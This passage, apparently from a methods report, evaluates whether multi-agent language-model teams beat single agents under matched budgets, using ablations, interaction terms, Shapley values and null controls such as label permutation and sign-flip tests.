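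Tran and Kiela also tested what happens when an agent cannot use its context well, by damaging the reasoning that Qwen3 wrote before answering. When they replaced 30% of the reasoning with random words, the single agent still beat the sequential team, 24.3% to 21.7%. When they replaced 70%, the team won, 22.5% to 20.0%. Masking 70% of the words gave the team a narrower lead, but the single agent stayed ahead when they deleted 70% or added irrelevant sentences.

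This fits the theory, though the test is artificial. The damage affected only the reasoning, so the messages between the team's agents arrived intact, which may have protected the team. Deleting 70% of the reasoning lowered the single agent's score by only about three points, so the reasoning cannot have mattered much on these questions. A better test for science would use long, messy records that agents actually misread.

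### Teams that design themselves

Some multi-agent systems choose their own agents, roles and connections. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six such systems with five-sample voting. The table gives the results for GPT-5 and the total cost of each method, including any search for a good design. SMFR is a set of finance problems written for the study.

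| Benchmark | One answer | Five-sample vote | Best of six automatic systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 87.1%, $7 | 87.4%, $46 | 87.0%, $39 |
| HLE-Maths (advanced mathematics) | 29.9%, $34 | 33.9%, $116 | 38.2%, $1,288 |
| SWE-Bench Lite (software repair) | 43.9%, $15 | 57.1%, $286 | 56.0%, $227 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding documents) | 83.3%, $13 | 83.9%, $67 | 81.6%, $126 |
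| SMFR (investment problems) | 48.5%, $147 | 57.0%, $478 | 63.0%, $910 |

Choosing the best of six systems after seeing the results overstates the teams' performance, yet voting still beats them on three benchmarks. The table also overstates voting's performance slightly, because it uses voting's best score across set-ups. On GPQA-Diamond and BrowseComp-Plus, even voting gains little over a single answer, which uses a fraction of the compute.

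The evidence for the automatic systems is stronger on HLE-Maths, where MAS-Orchestra scored 37.6% for $147, about the cost of voting with six samples. It answered about six more of the 168 questions correctly than the five-sample vote did. DyLAN, another automatic system, beat voting on GPQA-Diamond with two other models and cost less both times. Jwalapuram and colleagues are right that the advantage is unreliable, but their abstract's claim that these systems "consistently underperform" is too strong.

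Their inspection of the systems suggests why the extra spending helped so little. AFlow, which searches for a good workflow, produced 14 final designs, but seven of them just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which amounts to voting. In MAS-Zero, a model selects final answers from those produced in successive rounds of design, and fewer than 15% of its selections came from the later rounds.

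Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a team of agents by hand for SMFR. Each problem contains price tables for several companies and a list of trades by several investors, and the task is to find which investor could have met a profit target first or last. One agent turns the question into a structured plan, another finds the relevant prices and dates, and a third calculates profits from those extracts alone. A Python script processes the investors in parallel and picks the one that answers the question.

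With GPT-5, this team scored 96.5% for $555, while voting scored 57.0% for $478. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the team raised accuracy from 26.1% to 36.1% at about a third of the cost of voting. GPT-4o gained almost nothing because it kept making retrieval and arithmetic mistakes however the designers divided the work.

A gain of almost 40 points at similar cost is too large to attribute to luck or spending. It is also consistent with the data processing argument, since each calculation starts from a short extract instead of a crowded table. But the script coordinated the work and made the final comparison, and the designers knew how to solve the problems because they had written the program that generated them. The evaluation lacks a single GPT-5 agent with the same plan and script, which would separate the value of passing extracts between agents from the value of the designers' knowledge.

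### When discussion beats voting

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached a more favourable conclusion about teams. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. One answer per question scored 64.3%. At budgets they describe as comparable, voting over ten attempts scored 68.7%, debate 70.0% and mixture-of-agents 71.4%.

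In a mixture-of-agents, several copies of a model answer the question, then each copy in the next layer reads all the answers and writes an improved one. A last copy combines the results. The best version had five copies and four layers, or 16 answers in total. Voting stopped improving at around ten attempts, while the mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest budget tested, about 20 times the compute of one answer.

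The measure of compute helps explain the result. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated processing time on a particular set of chips, where a model can read many tokens at once but must write them one by one. By their formulas, writing a token takes about 12 times as long as reading one. Suppose a copy reads five answers of 400 tokens each and writes one of the same length. This uses six times as many tokens as writing an answer independently, but only about 1.4 times as much processing time. Processing time is a sensible measure for someone who owns the chips, but the mixture would have looked much less efficient under a total-token budget.

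Each accuracy score has a margin of error of about three points either way. These separate margins can't show whether a 2.7-point gap is real, but a question-by-question comparison might, since all the methods answered the same questions. The best debate and mixture settings were also chosen from many combinations by their scores on these same questions, while voting had only the number of attempts to vary, so debate and mixture had more chances to score well by luck. However, the mixture also did well across neighbouring settings, on a second benchmark and with a smaller model, so luck seems unlikely to explain its whole result.

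A larger doubt is that the result may not apply to current models. Llama 3.1 does not reason at length before it answers, so reading other answers may prompt it to reconsider its own, which newer models already do without help. Wunderlich and colleagues themselves recommend voting when the budget is at most about three times the compute needed for a single answer.

### A team with matched experiments

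*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) tested a team of agents on work much closer to research. AutoScientists has no central planner. Its agents propose changes to a machine-learning program on a shared forum, criticise one another's proposals, form groups around promising ideas, and record failures so that other agents don't repeat them. The comparator was Autoresearch, a single agent that improves a program step by step.

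On a task to improve the training of a small language model, the team needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took the single agent 65. When both systems then tried to improve a program the team had found, the team made seven accepted improvements and the single agent made none in 100 experiments. Across 24 biomedical tasks, the team averaged the 74th percentile on public leaderboards and the single agent averaged the 66th.

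Gao and colleagues describe the number of experiments, the underlying model and the hardware as matched. But their abstract, method and implementation details give no common token limit, and the default team has nine agents that read, discuss and rank ideas before running any experiments. The team may have chosen better experiments because it used far more tokens thinking about each one.

That would still be a useful result for a laboratory with scarce GPUs and cheap tokens. To attribute it to the exchange between agents, testers would have to let Autoresearch use as many tokens per experiment as the team, for example by drafting nine proposals and criticising them all before choosing one. Both systems should also start with the same record of past failures. On the biomedical tasks, the team received a menu of modelling approaches, which counts as extra information unless the single agent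 had it too.

The seven-to-zero difference in accepted improvements is striking, but improvements within a run are not independent, because one good idea can lead to several more. Repeated runs would show how often the single agent gets stuck.

### Six benchmarks, opposite results

The study by Kim and colleagues is the broadest of these comparisons. It covers 260 configurations, combining nine models, one single-agent design and four team designs on six benchmarks. In independent teams, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs. Centralised teams have an agent in charge, decentralised teams debate as equals, and hybrid teams do both. The percentages are relative to the single agent's score:

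| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 0.349 | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 0.318 | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 0.629 | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.344 | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
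| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 0.522 | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 0.568 | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The teams averaged a loss of 0.3%, but results varied widely between tasks. Records of the runs help explain the extremes. In the finance tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, but a team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check an inventory that every agent could already see.

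Kim and colleagues say that all systems had matched budgets of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial, but their other figures are hard to reconcile with this. The single agent and the centralised teams had almost the same success rate overall (0.466 and 0.463), yet the single agent achieved 67.7 successes per thousand tokens, in the paper's units, and the centralised teams 21.5. This implies the teams used about three times as many tokens. The extra tokens could therefore account for some of the gain in finance. The losses in PlanCraft are also uncertain, because each agent in a team was allowed fewer steps and may have run out before finishing.

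The study also lacks a voting comparator. Its independent teams come closest, but a program joins their answers without comparing them or taking a majority vote. Their poor results are therefore weak evidence of how self-consistency would have performed.

### The 45% rule and a test with customers

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to predict a system's score from the model, the task and the type of team. Its cross-validated $R^2$ is 0.373, meaning it accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores among configurations left out of the fitting. An equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little.

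The best-known result from this equation is a rule of thumb that teams help if a single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of tasks and hurt if it succeeds on more. The equation's term for this effect is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the results coming from only six benchmarks ($p = 0.105$), though the effect is plausible because a strong agent leaves less to improve.

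Chance can also produce the same pattern. If a single agent has an unlucky run on 20 tasks, its score falls and the team's apparent gain rises, even if the team is no better. Kim and colleagues checked the rule on two benchmarks with 20 tasks each. It was right in 15 of 16 cases, but they took the best of four teams each time.

Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service, where an agent has to follow company policy while a customer, played by another model, reveals information bit by bit. In the multi-agent team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, one used the database and one advised on policy. Yang and Shi preregistered the study and ran about 7,950 conversations, with a shared limit on output tokens based on how many the single agent had used.

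Thirteen comparisons, covering six models and three kinds of service, passed basic checks. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. In the main analysis of 12 comparisons, the team lost by an average of 28 points (95% interval 12 to 44). It lost by 13 and 22 points in two cases where the 45% rule predicts a gain. Without any token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically used.

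This is strong evidence against this particular team, which had a serious fault. The planning agent could not see the descriptions of the database tools, and when the database agent was told to change records, it failed to follow the order exactly about three quarters of the time. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the full study with it. The results also depend on which model plays the simulated customer. Changing that model gave the team a 10-point lead in the case that had ended in a tie.

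### Which tasks suit a team

The most promising sign that a team will help is that the work splits into parts agents can finish separately. The finance tasks and the SMFR problems split this way, while crafting an object or serving one customer does not, because each step changes the situation for the next. But researchers have mostly identified this structure after seeing the results. Kim and colleagues' complexity score is almost the same for finance (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419), even though the two had opposite results. The score is also partly based on how much teams lost on each benchmark, so using it to predict those losses would be circular. A better test would have people rate how well each task divides before anyone runs it.

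Teams can also help more when a single agent struggles with its context, as with the most heavily damaged reasoning in Tran and Kiela and probably in SMFR. Long input alone does not make a team useful. A team helps if one agent can reduce the input to a short, accurate extract, but an extract that omits something needed later makes the results worse.

Gains depend on both the difficulty of the task and the ability of the model. In the study by Wunderlich and colleagues, a budget 15 to 20 times that of a single answer raised accuracy by 9.0 points on hard questions but only 2.2 on easy ones. The automatic systems made their clearest gains in advanced mathematics, and only with the two strongest models. Gains seem most likely on tasks that a model often fails as a whole but can do in pieces.

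The number of tools is a weaker guide. Kim and colleagues suggest that teams do worse on tasks with many tools, but their decentralised teams gained slightly on Workbench, which has 16 tools, the most of any benchmark in the study. With only six benchmarks, any effect of tool count is hard to separate from other differences between them.

Many scientific projects involve both searching and judgement. For example, agents can search climate records, mosquito surveys and medical reports separately, but someone then has to judge how the findings bear on one another. A team may well improve the search without improving the judgement. To check this, testers can give a single agent everything the team gathered and compare its conclusions with the team's. They can then repeat the comparison with the single agent doing its own search on the same compute budget as the team.

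## Ablations: removing one part of the workflow at a time

A team that beats a single agent on an equal budget must be doing something useful, but the win does not show which part of the workflow is responsible. To find out, testers can run ablations. If a workflow predicts outbreaks from several channels, for instance, they could rerun it without any one of these:

| What testers remove | Example | What a lower score suggests |
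|---|---|---|
| An evidence channel | Delete the mosquito surveys | The surveys contain useful information |
| An agent | Delete the mosquito agent and let the climate agent read the surveys | The work needs a separate agent, or more compute |
| A role description | Replace "You are an entomologist" with "You are an assistant" | The wording of the prompt helped |
| Communication | Keep every agent, but hide the others' results from each | The exchange between agents helped |

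Only the last removal tests coordination directly. Deleting the mosquito surveys might lower the workflow's AUROC by 0.10, but a simple sum of the evidence could lose just as much without them, so the drop would not show that the mosquito specialist is essential to the team.

The removal also has to be complete. *RELIC* (2026), a study of multi-agent planning, reruns each ablation from scratch so that no cached information from the full system remains. If the climate agent keeps a file it wrote after reading the mosquito agent's results, deleting the mosquito agent may appear to make no difference.

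### Role descriptions

Jwalapuram and colleagues tested role descriptions in DyLAN, one of the automatic systems they compared. DyLAN normally gives its four agents different roles, which for the science questions in GPQA-Diamond are a general assistant, a theoretical physicist, a molecular chemist and a cellular biologist. A team of identical assistants scored 54.41%, compared with 53.40% for the team with expert roles. The difference is fewer than two of the 166 questions, so it doesn't show that identical assistants are better, but it gives no sign that the expert roles helped.

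A likely reason is that the role descriptions add no information, since calling the model a chemist does not give it any new facts about chemistry. The agents also had little to discuss, since they agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5. The role test does not measure the value of discussion, because the agents could talk to one another in every version.

*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) seems to contradict this result, but it tested wrong roles rather than missing ones. A prompt that calls the model a historian may mislead it on a chemistry question, while "assistant" leaves it free to use what it knows. The paper took teams designed by a system called AgentDropout and replaced either their roles or their connections with ones learned in another domain. Replacing the roles did more damage on most datasets. The exception was MuSiQue,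 where each question requires several linked facts. Replacing the connections there lowered the score by 5.36 points, compared with an average of 0.42 on the other five datasets.

### Agents

Deleting an agent removes its role, its share of the compute and its messages together, and may also stop the whole system. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang et al., 2026) points out that a team cannot run without its orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, so the orchestrator looks extremely valuable even if it does its job badly. Keeping the role but giving it to a different model instead measures how much the agent's own ability matters.

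Asking a model to predict the effect of removing a part takes fewer resources than rerunning the system, but is unreliable. On a Minecraft planning benchmark, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because the model predicted success where the reduced team failed.

Removing an agent sometimes improves a team's performance. Lu and colleagues used 100 office tasks to rank a team's agents by how much removing each one helped. They then removed the top-ranked agent and tested the team on 200 other tasks. Success rose by 3.5 percentage points and token use fell by 26.5%.

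Gao and colleagues removed the three analysts from AutoScientists, their nine-agent team, and gave the analysts' duties to the six agents that run experiments. On the task of improving the training of a small language model, the best result worsened from 0.9777 to 0.9817 (lower is better). A team of one analyst and one experimenter matched the full team's 0.9777. Having a dedicated analyst seems to have mattered more than having many agents, although each figure comes from a single run.

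### Communication

Agents can exchange results through messages, shared files, a common memory or an orchestrator's summaries. Blocking only one of these routes measures the value of that route. Gao and colleagues ran one ablation in which agents could not comment on one another's proposals and results but could still read a shared record of every experiment. In another, they removed both the comments and the record, so each agent worked alone.

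| Task and measure | Full team | No comments | No comments or shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a drug blocks a heart channel (AUROC) | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Which cells signal to each other (odds ratio) | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| How strongly drugs bind to blood proteins (correlation) | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Training a language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

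The last column comes closest to removing all coordination. By that measure, coordination helped a great deal on the cell-signalling task and very little on the heart-channel task. On both drug tasks, removing the comments and the record together did less harm than removing the comments alone. Perhaps a shared record draws every agent towards the same idea, and the comments counteract this. The difference could also be due to chance, since these too are single runs.

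The clearest effect of communication comes from a benchmark published in June 2026. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, introduced ALEM, a survival game in which agents gather resources, craft tools and fight. It has separate scores for ordinary progress and for tasks that require coordination, each given as a percentage of the maximum reward. On the hardest setting, removing one ability at a time from the agents gave these results:

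| Version | Gemini 3.1 Pro, coordination | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | Gemma 4 31B, coordination | Gemma 4 31B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| No communication | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| No written memory | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Reasoning reduced (Gemini) or off (Gemma) | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Removing communication caused the largest drop in coordination for both models, mainly because of how the tasks are designed. Some require two or more agents to act on the same target in the same turn, and in the strictest of these an agent acting alone earns nothing. In others, one agent starts a job and a teammate has to finish it within a short time. Without messages, agents have to guess when their teammates will act. Over a third of Gemini's messages dealt with timing.

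ALEM is therefore a good test of how well agents coordinate when they have to, but it cannot show whether a scientific question requires coordination. The ordinary score more closely resembles most scientific benchmarks, where one agent could in principle produce the whole answer. Removing communication lowered that score by 2.2 points for Gemini and raised it by 1.0 for Gemma.

Messages can help agents agree on a plan at the start or adjust it later. To separate these two uses, one version of *AgentWorld* (2026), another benchmark designed to require several agents, gives the agents a shared plan written by people but doesn't let them communicate while they carry it out. Some agents stalled on steps that depended on a teammate, while agents with neither a plan nor messages acted on what they saw. A scientific team could stall in the same way if its literature search fails and the other agents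 keep waiting for the results.

### Redundant and interacting parts

Removing one part at a time can give misleading results even if every run is perfectly reliable. Suppose a workflow has two optional parts, A and B, and scores 0.60 without either. In one version, the parts are redundant because A is a reviewing agent and B is a test program that catches the same errors. In another, they interact because A finds errors and B corrects them, so neither is useful without the other.

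| Parts present | Score if A and B are redundant | Score if A and B interact |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the redundant version, removing either part alone leaves the score unchanged, so both look useless, although removing both would lower it by 0.20. In the interacting version, removing either part lowers the score by 0.20, so each appears responsible for the entire gain. The two losses add up to 0.40, twice what the parts contribute together.

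Testers can instead start with the bare workflow and add parts one at a time, but the credit each part gets then depends on the order. If the two parts are redundant, the first one added gets the full 0.20. If neither helps without the other, the second one added gets it all.

Running all four combinations resolves this. Write $S_{AB}$ for the score with both parts, $S_A$ and $S_B$ for the scores with one, and $S_0$ for the score with neither. The interaction is

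$$I = S_{AB} - S_A - S_B + S_0.$$

It is −0.20 for the redundant parts and +0.20 for the interacting ones. Zero would mean that each part adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. It is 0.10 for both A and B in both versions. This divides the credit fairly but doesn't show whether the parts duplicate or depend on each other.

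Testing every combination soon requires many runs, because six parts already have 64 combinations. Lu and colleagues found that removing one agent at a time generally ranked the agents much as the Shapley value did and used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. The rankings agreed much less on the office tasks, where two of the agents had the same role. On those tasks, most agents appeared to add almost nothing to the full team, even though they were useful in smaller teams.

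*ScienceClaw* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows the opposite pattern. It describes an agent, unrelated to the ScienceClaw × Infinite system, that saves successful repairs to its own methods for later use. In six ablations, each removing one feature, the agent kept only 15%, 46%, 55%, 59%, 59% and 60% of its gain over a version that never updates. The losses add up to 306% of the gain, so they cannot be separate contributions. Some of the removals overlap. For example, stopping the agent from saving new tools also stops it from saving tools and instructions as linked pairs, which is the feature removed in another ablation.

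ALEM shows a milder case, in which Gemini's three losses in coordination add up to 24.4 points, more than the 17.5 it could lose. Reducing Gemini's reasoning also shortened its average message from 132 characters to 53, so that ablation removed some of the communication.

When testers cannot test every combination, they can name in advance the pairs of parts that seem likely to duplicate or depend on each other, then remove the parts in each pair both separately and together.

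### The budget that a removal frees

Removing part of a workflow usually frees some of its budget. Suppose a reviewing agent uses 30% of a team's tokens, and the team scores 0.80. Without the reviewer, it scores 0.74 if those tokens go unspent, but 0.79 if the other agents use them for more attempts. The reviewer therefore adds 0.06 over leaving the tokens unspent and 0.01 over spending them on more attempts. Only the second comparison has matched compute, so a claim about coordination should rest on it. The first is still useful to someone who wants to know how much the score would fall if they dropped the reviewer to save money.

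The remaining agents must also be able to use the budget well. On the language-model task, Gao and colleagues' isolated agents reached 0.9833, while Autoresearch, a single agent, reached 0.9790 in 50 experiments. If isolated agents split a budget of that size, each can build on only a handful of its own experiments, while the single agent can build on all 50. The full team leads the isolated agents by 0.0056 but the single agent by only 0.0013, which is less than twice the typical spread between repeated runs. Comparing the team only with isolated agents can therefore exaggerate the benefit of exchange between agents when experiments have to build on earlier ones, so testers should report both comparisons.

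### Adding coordination to three AI scientists

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?*, used the cumulative approach in October 2026. They started with three existing multi-agent research systems, called ARK, Agent Laboratory and EvoScientist, and ran each in four conditions:

- **Native execution:** the system follows its own workflow.
- **Communication:** agents can also exchange structured requests and results, but the original workflow still decides which agent acts next.
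- **Runtime selection:** the agent that has just acted chooses the next one, based on the files so far, the unsolved problems and the remaining budget.
- **Contracts and verification:** each chosen agent also receives a written statement of what it must produce, and a verifier checks the resulting files and passes its verdict to the next agent.

The tasks came from ResearchClawBench, which gives a system the question, data and related literature of a real paper but withholds the paper itself. GPT-5.5 graded the reports against a weighted list of criteria, with a maximum of 100. These are the mean scores:

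| Condition | ARK (5 tasks) | Agent Laboratory (10 tasks) | EvoScientist (10 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native execution | 16.66 | 5.47 | 15.99 |
| + Communication | 17.40 | 9.63 | 12.07 |
| + Runtime selection | **18.42** | **12.08** | **18.53** |
| + Contracts and verification | 17.98 | 9.88 | 15.96 |

Runtime selection scored highest on all three systems, and adding contracts and verification lowered the mean each time. Communication alone helped two systems and hurt EvoScientist. However, each figure comes from one run per task, all with the same random seed, and a single task can change a mean substantially. EvoScientist's mean fell from 15.99 to 12.07, a total loss of 39.2 points over ten tasks. Physics-002, a task about the accuracy of quantum circuits, accounts for 28.8 of those points because its score dropped from 39.2 to 10.4. Scores also fell on seven of the other nine tasks,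 but the average loss across those nine was only 1.2 points.

Physics-002 also accounts for most of the apparent harm from contracts and verification. Without this task, EvoScientist's mean rises slightly when contracts and verification are added, from 15.80 to 15.90, and Agent Laboratory's falls only from 10.69 to 10.49. ARK's decline does not depend on Physics-002, but it is just 0.44 points over five tasks.

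The records of EvoScientist's runs suggest how one task could have such an effect. With runtime selection, a reviewer noticed that the report was only 39 bytes long, although the code and figures were ready. The next agent wrote a 337-line report, and the run scored 43.10. With contracts and verification added, a reviewer found an inconsistent error estimate, and a planner proposed a fix. The planner then kept control until the run reached its 14-step limit, without changing any scientific files, and the run scored 16.45. A different random seed might have produced either outcome in either condition.

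The conditions also differ in spending. Liu and colleagues set budget limits but could not confirm that every run had the same limits, and actual use varied widely. EvoScientist's estimated cost per task rose from $15.44 in native execution to $50.40 with runtime selection, so extra compute could explain its gain of 2.54 points. Agent Laboratory's cost fell from $7.09 to $4.33, so extra compute cannot explain its larger gain.

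Native execution already includes some coordination, since these systems pass work between specialised agents, so the experiment measures the effect of adding more. It also never tests runtime selection without the added communication, so the two might interact as A and B do above. The experiment adds contracts and verification together, so their separate effects are unknown.

One ablation by Gao and colleagues also combined two changes, giving AutoScientists predefined teams and stopping agents from changing teams later. It scored 0.9833 on the language-model task, where lower is better, compared with 0.9777 for the full system. They ran two more versions to separate the changes. Letting the agents form their own teams, then fixing those teams, improved the score to 0.9806. Starting with the exact teams that the full system had formed improved it to 0.9794. Reorganising during the run might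 explain the remaining gap of 0.0017.

Liu and colleagues also tried five tasks from another benchmark, DiscoveryBench, and the order changed. Contracts and verification gave the largest average gain over native execution, 25.9 points, compared with 19.1 for communication and 18.1 for runtime selection. Individual results were again extreme. On one task, contracts and verification raised Agent Laboratory's score from 0 to 100 and lowered EvoScientist's from 12.5 to 0.

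## Null controls: shuffled labels, random mappings and missing or reversed data

If testers delete the mosquito agent's report in an ablation, the other agents also have less to read, which alone may change how they reason. In a null control, testers leave a report in place but make it meaningless, for example by substituting the report on another region. A baseline is a different method applied to the real evidence.

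### The label permutation test

The most common null control replaces the labels. Take the three planets and three false alarms from the start of this report, which a method ranked with an AUROC of 8/9. To find out how easily luck could do as well, testers follow these steps:

1. Calculate the AUROC with the real labels.
2. Keep all six scores as they are, and deal out the labels again at random (three "planet", three "false alarm").
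3. Calculate the AUROC with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat many times, and count the shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels.
5. Calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles at least as good}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}.$$

With only six cases, testers can try all 20 labellings, and $p$ is 0.10, the same chance as before. Even a perfect method could not get $p$ below 1/20 on this panel. A panel of 12 positives and 12 controls has 2,704,156 possible labellings, so testers usually try a random sample of them.

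The formula adds one because the real labelling is one of the possible labellings. If the scores are unrelated to the labels, the real AUROC is equally likely to take any place when ranked with those from 2,000 shuffles, so it comes first one time in 2,001. 2,000 shuffles therefore cannot give a $p$ below about 0.0005, however good the method is. Wang and Buehler used 2,000 shuffles for each of their disease and planet tasks and report $p<0.001$ for both, so at most one shuffle per task did as well as the real labels.

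Leaving out the added one can produce a $p$ of exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, describe a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would get a $p$ of zero even if no gene differed between the groups, and they would remain significant after any correction for the number of tests. With the added one, the formula is exact when every shuffle is different and slightly overstates $p$ when shuffles can repeat.

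Machine-learning researchers check classifiers by permuting the labels. Chemists have long used a version of this test, called y-scrambling, on models that predict a molecule's activity from its structure. A chemist with 30 molecules and several hundred structural measurements can fit almost any set of activities, so the chemist scrambles the activities, fits the model again, and checks whether it looks as good as the original.

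Refitting after each shuffle is essential whenever the method has learned anything from the labels. In the earlier example, a team picks the best of 20 useless channels on 12 matched pairs. Suppose that channel orders 10 pairs correctly. If the testers keep the same channel and randomly swap labels within pairs, only 79 of the 4,096 possible labellings do at least as well, so $p$ is 0.019. If they instead choose the best of the 20 channels again after every shuffle, as the team did, about 32% of shuffles do at least as well.

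Wang and Buehler kept the scores fixed each time they shuffled the labels. This is reasonable for the disease and planet tasks, where the weights are constants, although shuffling cannot reproduce adjustments that a person made to them. In their paradigm-shift task, the program learns its weights from the labels, so a permutation test should refit the weights after each shuffle.

### What a small p-value leaves open

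A small $p$ is good evidence that the scores are related to the labels, but it doesn't show how the relation arose. If no scores are tied and testers shuffle the labels freely, $p$ depends only on the AUROC and the number of cases. A team of fifty agents and a thermometer with the same AUROC on the same panel would then get the same $p$.

This matters because a single channel can do as well as the full workflow. Citations alone did so in the paradigm-shift task, so they would pass the test about as easily. A workflow will also pass if an agent found the answers on the web, or if whoever extracted the evidence knew which cases were positive. Either way, the scores are related to the labels, but for the wrong reason.

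### Matched pairs, clusters and time

Shuffling labels across all cases is valid only if any case could have had any label. Matched pairs don't meet this condition, because each pair must contain one positive and one control. The testers should instead toss a coin for each pair and swap the pair's two labels if the coin lands heads.

Shuffling labels freely can give a different result from swapping them only within pairs. The section on scoring included a workflow that ranked four outbreaks and four controls in the order O1 C1 O2 C2 O3 C3 O4 C4. Its AUROC was only 0.63, but it put every outbreak above its own control. With free shuffling, differences between regions hide this consistency, and $p$ is 0.34 because 24 of the 70 labellings do at least as well. With swaps inside pairs, $p$ is 0.06 because the real labelling is the best of the 16 possible. Wang and Buehler write that they randomly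 reassigned the labels on their matched panels, but they don't specify whether each reassignment stayed within pairs.

Ignoring clusters usually makes a result look stronger than it is. Suppose a panel has 24 monthly records from each of ten regions. Five regions had epidemics, and every month in those regions counts as positive. The panel has 240 rows but only ten independent labels. Testers should shuffle the labels by region, keeping each region's months together, which gives 252 labellings and a smallest possible $p$ of 0.004.

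Time order is harder to control for. If an epidemic fills the last two years of a ten-year record, anything that rose during the decade, such as smartphone ownership, will pass a test that shuffles individual months. Testers can instead move the epidemic as one block to random points in the record, which keeps neighbouring months together. But smartphone ownership would still match the epidemic's real position best, and only data on epidemics in other places or periods could rule it out.

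### Random mappings

Some workflows convert data from one form into another, and their builders credit the conversion rule for the results. To check this, testers replace the rule with random ones of the same type. Wang and Buehler did this for their task of turning drug molecules into musical harmonies, in which a fixed formula converts chemical measurements into harmonic features. They measured the share of each drug's three nearest neighbours that belong to the same medical class as the drug, using 16 drugs and therefore 48 neighbours in all.

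| Version | Share in the same class | Neighbours out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual formula | 0.271 | 13 |
| Random formulas, average | 0.224 | 10.75 |
| Shuffled drug labels, average | 0.125 | 6 |

The actual formula clearly beats shuffled labels, with $p$ at 0.0178 on this measure and 0.0004 on a related one. But random formulas achieve about two thirds of that gain, probably because a random formula of this kind keeps chemically similar molecules fairly close together. Most of the structure would then come from the chemical measurements themselves. The musical rule adds about two neighbours. The paper's main text gives only the average for random formulas, not how many reached 13, so it doesn't show whether those two neighbours are more than luck.

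### Swapping the methods

These controls all leave coordination unchanged, so they can't test its effect. Testers can do that by shuffling the names of the methods instead of the labels of the cases. If coordination makes no difference, it should not matter which of the two scores on a case came from the team and which came from its comparator. Testers can repeatedly swap the two scores at random within each case, recalculate the average difference, and count how often it is at least as large as the real one. This is often called a sign-flip test, because a swap reverses the sign of the difference.

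Suppose a team beats an equally equipped single agent by 6, 4, 3 and 1 points on four tasks and loses by 2 on a fifth. Its total lead is 12 points. Three of the 32 possible combinations of swaps give a lead of 12 or more, so $p$ is 3/32, or about 0.09. For AUROC, testers should first convert each method's scores to ranks, because the methods' raw scores may be on different scales.

The result is evidence about coordination only if the two systems are otherwise alike. Sign-flip tests are common in studies of how models communicate. Wang and Buehler's main text reports permutation results for the workflow against shuffled labels but none for its lead over a comparator, which are needed to support a claim about coordination.

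### Breaking the link between channels

Testers can also use a refinement of the label test for classifiers, in which they keep the labels fixed and shuffle one channel's values among the positive cases and, separately, among the controls. Each channel on its own still predicts the labels exactly as well as before, but one region's climate record is now paired with another region's mosquito survey.

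In the eclipsing-star example from the section on single agents, the signal was a planet exactly when two dips in starlight matched, and neither dip was useful alone. Shuffling the second dip within each class destroys the match, so a method that compares the dips falls to chance. If a workflow's score doesn't drop after such a shuffle, the workflow was probably treating its channels as separate evidence, as a simple sum does.

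A fall in the score after the shuffle would show that the workflow used the relationships between its pieces of evidence. A single agent reading everything could use them too, so the single agent and the sum should go through the same shuffle. The sum's score can also change if its channels tend to rise and fall together within a class.

### Messages from the wrong case

The most direct null control for exchange is to let agents communicate as usual but deliver messages about a different case. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, did this with teams of small language models that pass on their internal numerical states instead of text. The last agent in the team answered each problem with no message, with the correct message, and with messages of similar length about four other problems from the same test. The gain from communication then splits exactly into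 two parts:

$$\text{right} - \text{none} = (\text{right} - \text{wrong}) + (\text{wrong} - \text{none}),$$

where each word stands for the accuracy with that kind of message. The last bracket is the effect of receiving any message at all, and the one before it is the value of the content.

| Test and model | Total gain (points) | From any message | From the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
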